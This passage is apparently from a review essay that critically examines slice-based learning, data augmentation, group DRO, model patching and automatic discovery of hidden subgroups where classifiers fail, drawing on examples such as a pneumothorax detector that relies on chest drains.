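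With the labels corrected, the results are positive but modest. Slice-based learning has the highest overall score and the highest average slice gain on all three datasets, but on CoLA and CyDet its overall gain over the ordinary network is smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The gain on RTE is larger, at roughly three times its standard error over five runs, so luck with random starting points probably doesn't explain it. Hand-tuned weights did almost as well on RTE, so the result is evidence that some attention to slices helps, but little evidence of which method is best.

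The test sets were also small. RTE's had 275 sentence pairs, so a slice with a tenth of them would hold about 27, and one more correct answer would raise its accuracy by almost 4 points. Picking the largest gain among ten such slices is likely to exaggerate the benefit. Some slices also included sentences that didn't fit their names. For example, the printed function for sentences containing "or" matches those two letters anywhere, so it also marks sentences containing "for" or "word".

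I put the least weight on CyDet. Chen and colleagues trained on several video clips but took both validation and test frames from one other clip, in alternating batches of five. Neighbouring frames look nearly the same, so choosing settings on the validation frames is close to choosing them on the test frames. Testing on one clip also doesn't measure how the model would do on other roads. And the slicing functions included detectors for people and bicycles, which together make up a cyclist, so training the indicator heads on their output gave slice-based learning information about the answer that the ordinary network never received.

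### Against data programming

Chen and colleagues took two text datasets with existing labelling functions and reused each function as a slicing function, ignoring which label it assigned. They then trained their model on labels produced by data programming, Snorkel's way of weighting labelling functions.

Overall F1 rose from 41.9 to 42.8 at finding married couples in news articles, and from 56.4 to 57.7 at finding chemicals that cause diseases in medical abstracts. The headline average gain of 1.1 is correct here. The proposed explanation is that data programming weights each rule by its pattern of votes, while the slice-based model also uses the text and can learn where a rule is useful. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how much these two gains varied between runs.

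### SuperGLUE and production systems

SuperGLUE is a set of difficult language-understanding tasks with a public leaderboard. Chen and colleagues credit slicing with raising the aggregate score by 2.7 points over earlier submissions that used the same large version of BERT. Gains on individual tasks included 2.5 points on Words in Context and 2.4 on COPA, which tests cause and effect. The Stanford AI Lab post reports a gain of 4.0 points, but credits it to labelling, transformation and slicing functions together. The 2.7-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of slicing either, because the paper has no matching run without it.

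The largest claimed gain is the least documented. Chen and colleagues write that production systems "anecdotally" gained up to 40 F1 points on critical slices, and cite a paper on Apple's system for building and monitoring machine-learning products. That paper, *Overton* (Ré, Niu and colleagues, 2019), reports a gain of "over 50 points of F1" on a slice of rare, complex disambiguations, using the same training data. It doesn't give the size of the slice or the scores before and after. Christopher Ré co-wrote both papers, so *Overton* isn't independent support.

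*Overton* also reports that whole products made between 1.7 and 5.6 times fewer errors than the systems they replaced. Besides slicing, the new systems learned several tasks at once and relied heavily on weak supervision, and the paper doesn't separate the effects of these changes. It does show that engineers at a large company used slices in running products, often to improve one feature even when the overall score didn't change.

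### Tests by other groups

The most informative outside test is Penha and Hauff's *Slice-Aware Neural Ranking* (2020). They added the slice components to a BERT model that ranks possible answers to a question, and wrote slicing functions for hard cases, such as questions that are long or share few words with the right answer. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant answers rank near the top.

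The score rose on three of four datasets, for example from 0.850 to 0.883 on ANTIQUE, a set of open-ended questions. It fell from 0.830 to 0.818 on MSDialog, a set of technical-support conversations. Penha and Hauff then replaced their functions with ten that each marked a random half of the training data. These random slices also raised the average score across the four datasets, which was 0.796 for the ordinary model, 0.808 with designed slices and 0.811 with random slices.

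Random slices can't direct the model to its weak points. Penha and Hauff suggest that part of the benefit is an ensemble effect, in which several predictors trained on different samples do better together than one does alone. The extra parameters, 6 million on top of 110 million for one dataset, may also have contributed. Careful design still seems to matter for performance on the slices, since on two datasets the designed functions raised slice scores significantly more than the random ones. Chen and colleagues had no random-slice control, so some of their gains could have the same causes.

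Two papers from Amazon's Alexa group extended the method. The original formula works only for two-class tasks, because with more classes each expert produces several scores and |P| no longer has one number per slice. In *Learning Slice-Aware Representations with Mixture of Attentions* (2021), Wang, Lee and colleagues dropped the confidences for tasks with more than two classes and added a second set of weights, computed by comparing the backbone's features with a learned prototype of each slice. They also retested the original method on CoLA. F1 rose from 60 to 71 on long sentences and from 65 to 72 on questions, while the overall score fell from 70 to 69. This supports the central claim that the method improves performance on slices with little overall loss, but their baseline was weak, with a Matthews correlation of 24, against 57.8 for the ordinary network in the 2019 paper.

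The other Alexa paper shows how small the benefit can be in a mature product. In *Handling Long-Tail Queries with Slice-Aware Conversational Systems*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2021) used data from live traffic to test a model that chooses which application should handle each spoken request. They made slices of 20 rare kinds of request. Accuracy on these rose by about 0.1 points, which they considered significant given Alexa's volume. Overall accuracy, already above 99%, barely changed. They measured accuracy as agreement with the existing system's choices, so the results don't show whether users got better answers.

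Slice-based learning compared more favourably with upsampling, which repeats rare examples in the training data. Upsampling reduced accuracy on 12 of the 20 kinds of request, by 2.41 points on average, while slice-based learning reduced it on five, by 0.21. Chen and colleagues had designed the method for deployments with hundreds of slices, but Wang and colleagues also warned that the model would grow more complex with, say, 200, because each slice needs its own indicator and expert.

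Recent work on slices focuses on an earlier step, finding the slices where a model fails. *CB-SLICE* (2026) groups an image classifier's mistakes and attaches keywords to each group. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) starts with a few examples that people have labeled by slice, then chooses more examples for people to label. The result is a function that decides whether an example belongs to a slice, similar to what a developer has to write by hand for slice-based learning.

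## Do these methods prevent failure on subpopulations?

Neither method prevents such failures in general. Slice-based learning can help only with a subset that someone has thought of and written a function for, and TANDA doesn't deal with subsets. These limits matter most when nobody knows the model is doing badly on some group.

### Groups nobody has named

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied such groups in X-ray datasets. Two of the four authors, Jared Dunnmon and Christopher Ré, had also worked on TANDA. The paper uses "hidden stratification" to mean that a labelled class contains unrecognised subsets, on which a model may do much worse than its average score suggests. A "lung cancer" label, for example, covers several kinds of tumour in different parts of the lung.

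Their most worrying case is a classifier for pneumothorax (collapsed lung) trained on a public dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The researchers then measured the classifier's AUC separately for cases with and without drains. AUC is a ranking score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

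The classifier's overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for pneumothorax cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. Drains were visible in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set, so the classifier could score well by detecting drains rather than the disease. It did worse on the more dangerous cases, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one is usually harmless.

The three AUCs aren't quite consistent. If Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared both groups with the same scans of patients without pneumothorax, an 80/20 weighted average of 0.94 and 0.77 would give an overall AUC of about 0.91, not 0.87. They don't explain which comparison scans they used, so the 17-point gap is best treated as approximate.

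They describe three ways to find such groups. The first, schema completion, is to list the important subgroups in advance and label the test set with them. When they did this for a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994, they found that it caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. This approach depends on experts thinking of the right subgroups, and a new treatment can make their list out of date.

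Error auditing, which exposed the chest drain problem, starts from the model's mistakes. An auditor looks through them for a pattern and then labels only the suspected group. This takes less work than labelling everything, but the auditor has to recognise the pattern, and may never see enough examples of a rare group to do so.

Algorithmic measurement clusters the test images by the network's internal features and compares the clusters' error rates. This worked well on the pneumothorax cases, where drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one. It failed on a collection of bone and joint X-rays. The classifier did badly on degenerative joint disease (an AUC of 0.76, against 0.91 overall), but that disease made up similar shares of the high-error and low-error clusters (12% and 8%). Even when clustering succeeds, someone has to look at the images and work out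 what they have in common.

A developer could have used slice-based learning on the pneumothorax classifier only after the audit, because until then nobody had a reason to write a slicing function for drains.

### Augmentation that harms some classes

TANDA was designed to make up for scarce labels and was judged mainly by overall scores. Later experiments with ordinary augmentation show that the average score can rise while performance on some subpopulations falls sharply.

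In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun trained the same kind of network on ImageNet's 1,000 classes with random crops of varying strength. At the strongest setting, a crop could keep as little as 8% of a picture. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. These figures are averages over 20 training runs. The harm carried over when the researchers reused the network on wildlife photographs, where accuracy on one class fell from 70% to 30%.

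Balestriero and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy on some classes partly by the fact that the same crop can preserve the label for one class and destroy it for another. Some objects are still recognisable from 8% of the picture, while others become hard to identify once half of it is gone. When they stopped cropping the classes that suffered, accuracy on those classes fell just as it had before.

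Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, explained why augmentation can hurt some classes. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars. The car pictures therefore need gentler cropping. Leaving the wheel pictures uncropped doesn't help, because the misleading crops come from the car pictures.

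They therefore picked the 50 classes whose false positives increased most under strong cropping, and gave each the crop strength that produced the fewest errors involving that class. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and "worst-hit" means the 50 classes whose accuracy fell most under strong cropping.

| Cropping policy | All 1,000 classes | 50 worst-hit classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8 | 53.9 |
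| Mild for every class | 74.7 | 59.1 |
| No random crops for harmed classes | 76.1 | 43.0 |
| Adjusted for classes that attract false positives | 76.7 | 56.3 |

The adjusted policy was a useful but partial fix. It recovered 2.4 points of the 5.2-point gap between strong and mild cropping on the worst-hit classes, while overall performance fell by only 0.1 points.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that some of the apparent harm came from ImageNet's labelling. Each picture has one label, although many pictures contain several objects or fit two classes equally well. When the researchers accepted any correct label, the loss on the worst-hit classes shrank from about 5 points to 1. "Barn spider", the original main example of harm, did best under the strongest cropping, so its case is mostly a labelling problem. Other errors were real, including the roughly one-tenth of examined confusions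 that were between unrelated things, such as bath towels and pillows.

Neither group tested TANDA, but its discriminator would accept an image of a wheel labelled "car", just as it would accept a 6 rotated into a 9, because both look real.

### Training for the worst group

A more direct approach is to change what training minimises. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the training data into known groups and minimised

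the largest of the groups' average losses

instead of the average over all examples. This is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. The finished model doesn't need to know which group an example belongs to, but training does.

One of their tests used photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. An ordinary network scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group. In another test, which used celebrities' hair colour and had few blond men, an ordinary network scored 94.8% on average but 41.1% on its worst group.

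On the celebrity photographs, group DRO at first had the same worst-group accuracy as ordinary training, 41.1%. The network was large enough to memorise the training set, so the loss was close to zero in every group and the new objective had nothing to correct. When training was stopped early, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% with group DRO, compared with 25.0% with ordinary training. Average accuracy was lower with group DRO, at 91.8% compared with 94.6%.

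The objective covers only the training data. In one run on the bird images, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues improved worst-group results substantially, but low loss on a small training group doesn't guarantee good results on new examples from it.

### Converting examples between subgroups

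Ré's group returned to augmentation a year later, this time targeting subgroups. In *Model Patching* (2020), Goel, Gu and colleagues observed that earlier learned augmentation addressed scarce data and did not aim to improve robustness in a prescribed way. Their method learns how the subgroups of a class differ, then trains the classifier to ignore that difference.

Their main practical example is skin cancer. In the dataset they used, about half of the benign lesions had a coloured bandage in the picture and none of the malignant ones did, so a classifier could learn to treat a bandage as a sign of good health. The method has two stages:

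1. A CycleGAN learns to convert benign images with bandages into ones without, and the reverse. It consists of two image generators, each paired with a discriminator that checks whether the results look real. Converting an image there and back should return the original, which discourages the generators from altering the lesion.
2. The classifier trains on the original images and their converted versions. A penalty grows when its predictions differ between versions of the same image. The training loss also includes a form of group DRO, which takes the worst subgroup's loss within each class and averages these over the classes.

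On the skin images, worst-group accuracy was 65.6% with ordinary training, 65.0% with group DRO and 77.5% with model patching. Goel and colleagues report a gain of 11.7 points over group DRO, but the difference in their table is 12.5.

There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, some of the gain in accuracy on malignant lesions may come from the classifier simply calling more lesions malignant. The AUC was 92.5 on a 100-point scale with both ordinary training and model patching, so the new classifier was no better overall at ranking malignant lesions above benign ones. Second, the same figures appear in an appendix as validation results, which would mean they come from the images used to choose the settings.

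The results on bird images show more clearly which parts of the method matter. Worst-group accuracy was 72.7% with ordinary training, 83.8% with group DRO and 89.1% with model patching. Ordinary training with the CycleGAN's images added reached only 76.9%. In a separate comparison, the researchers replaced the CycleGAN with standard alterations such as rotations, flips and colour changes, and kept the rest of the method. At its best setting, this version scored 88.5%, against 89.1% with the CycleGAN.

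So most of the gain in worst-group accuracy seems to come from the penalty and the worst-group loss. The CycleGAN did reduce the largest accuracy gap between subgroups of a class, from 6.5 points to 3.1. TANDA's image experiments included a similar penalty for inconsistent predictions, but no worst-group loss.

### Three ways to handle the chest drain

The chest X-rays make a useful comparison, although none of the three papers reports a test on them.

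With slice-based learning, a developer would write a function that marks scans without a drain, perhaps by searching the radiologists' reports for mentions of drains. The slice's expert would train only on those scans, some with pneumothorax and some without. If the function were accurate, the expert couldn't use drains as a clue, because none of its scans would have one. This is an advantage, but the final prediction would still combine that expert with the others, including one trained on every scan.

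Model patching would try to stop the classifier from relying on drains. A CycleGAN would erase the drain from some pneumothorax scans and add one to others, and a penalty would train the classifier to give both versions the same answer. This works if the drain is the only difference between the two groups. But a drain helps the lung re-expand, so treated and untreated lungs probably look different as well. The generator might then learn to shrink the pneumothorax whenever it adds a drain, and the classifier would train on scans that no longer match their labels.

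Group DRO would sort the training scans into four groups, by whether they show a pneumothorax and whether they show a drain, and concentrate training on the group with the highest loss. It needs no generated images or extra network parts, but a person or program has to label which training scans contain drains.

The objectives also differ. Suppose the loss is 0.2 on the 80% of pneumothorax cases with a drain and 1.0 on the 20% without one, which gives an average of 0.36. Changing the model so that these losses became 0.1 and 1.2 would lower the average to 0.32. This would be an improvement under the objective of ordinary training but not under that of group DRO, because the worst group's loss would rise from 1.0 to 1.2.

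Slice-based learning falls somewhere between the two. Chen and colleagues add a separate loss for each slice's expert, which would discourage such a change within the expert for undrained scans. But the loss on the final prediction is an ordinary average, and no part of the total loss singles out the worst slice. The method often improved slices in their tests, but its objective doesn't prevent the model from lowering accuracy on one slice to raise the average.

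### Finding the groups automatically

All three approaches depend on someone knowing about the drain. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have tried to find subpopulations that nobody has recorded.

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) adapted Domino, a method from a 2022 paper that Ré and Dunnmon co-wrote. Bissoto's team clustered images into 15 groups using the classifier's predictions and features from CLIP, a general-purpose image model. They first tested this on chest X-rays to which they had added two artificial marks. The clustering exposed the accuracy gaps that the marks caused, without using labels for either mark.

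On real scans, the clustering consistently found groups in which a classifier for enlarged hearts was less than 60% accurate, compared with around 90% for most groups. Splitting the same scans by 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other illnesses, revealed no group with accuracy that low. The discovered groups also didn't match those attributes well, so a hospital would know that a problem existed but not what the affected scans had in common.

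Their most striking result is a group of 738 skin lesions on which a cancer classifier was only 5% accurate. All but 17 of these lesions were benign, so at least 684 of the errors must have been false alarms. This may be weaker evidence of a hidden type of lesion than it seems, because the clustering gave heavy weight to the classifier's predictions and could easily have grouped lesions because the classifier called them malignant. In a dataset where cancer is rare, most such calls can be wrong even if the lesions have nothing else in common.

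Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, clustered X-rays by how much of each image's signal lies in coarse patterns and how much in fine detail, which can reflect the scanner and image processing. They used neither the classifier's features nor the medical content. The AUC varied more between these clusters than between random groups of the same sizes and with the same share of positive cases, so these profiles carry information about where a classifier fails.

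For fluid around the lungs, their worst group in one dataset had an AUC of 0.645, compared with 0.824 to 0.863 for groups based on age, sex or the direction of the X-ray. That matches the score of their outlier group, which pools every cluster of fewer than ten scans, so the worst group is probably a mix of odd images and not a single subpopulation. Outliers weren't always harder to classify. In another dataset, the classifier did better on them than average for two of the three conditions.

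In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used groups that are easier to interpret. Their system, CAPRA, estimates properties such as age band or image quality from the image itself, then corrects its estimates using a small set of images with real records. Existing methods for robust training can then use these estimated groups. CAPRA raised worst-group accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons across five such methods and three datasets. The exception was the strongest method for chest X-rays, whose worst-group accuracy fell from 77.7% to 74.5%. On skin lesions, the best worst-group accuracy was still only 49.4%.

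CAPRA can fill in missing records, but people still choose which properties it looks for. It would find the chest-drain problem only if someone had included drains among those properties, or if drains happened to be correlated with one of them. Li and colleagues caution that the estimates aren't exact and that the system needs testing at more hospitals.

### Ratner and Snorkel AI on evaluation

According to the host's summary of a more recent podcast interview, Chain of Thought's *Every AI Agent Has an Evaluation Gap*, Ratner argues that people's ability to build AI agents has outpaced their ability to measure them, and that this keeps most companies' agents out of real use. This is a view about measuring agents in general and doesn't provide evidence about slices.

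Discussing training at the start of the Chain of Thought transcript, Ratner argues that someone who wants a model to behave differently should get data, and that "you don't go and perform brain surgery on the neurons". This is close to his earlier case for working on data, but it fits poorly with slice-based learning, which left the training data unchanged and added parts to the network.

The recommendation to evaluate language models slice by slice comes from marketing by Ratner's company, Snorkel AI, not from a measured result. The company's *Data development* material describes slices as subsets that represent meaningful parts of a customer's business, which users build in much the same way as labelling functions. Users still define the slices, but for testing instead of training. The limit from 2019 still applies, because users have to think of a slice before they can test it. A hospital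 that never thought to separate its scans by chest drain would see only the overall AUC of 0.87.
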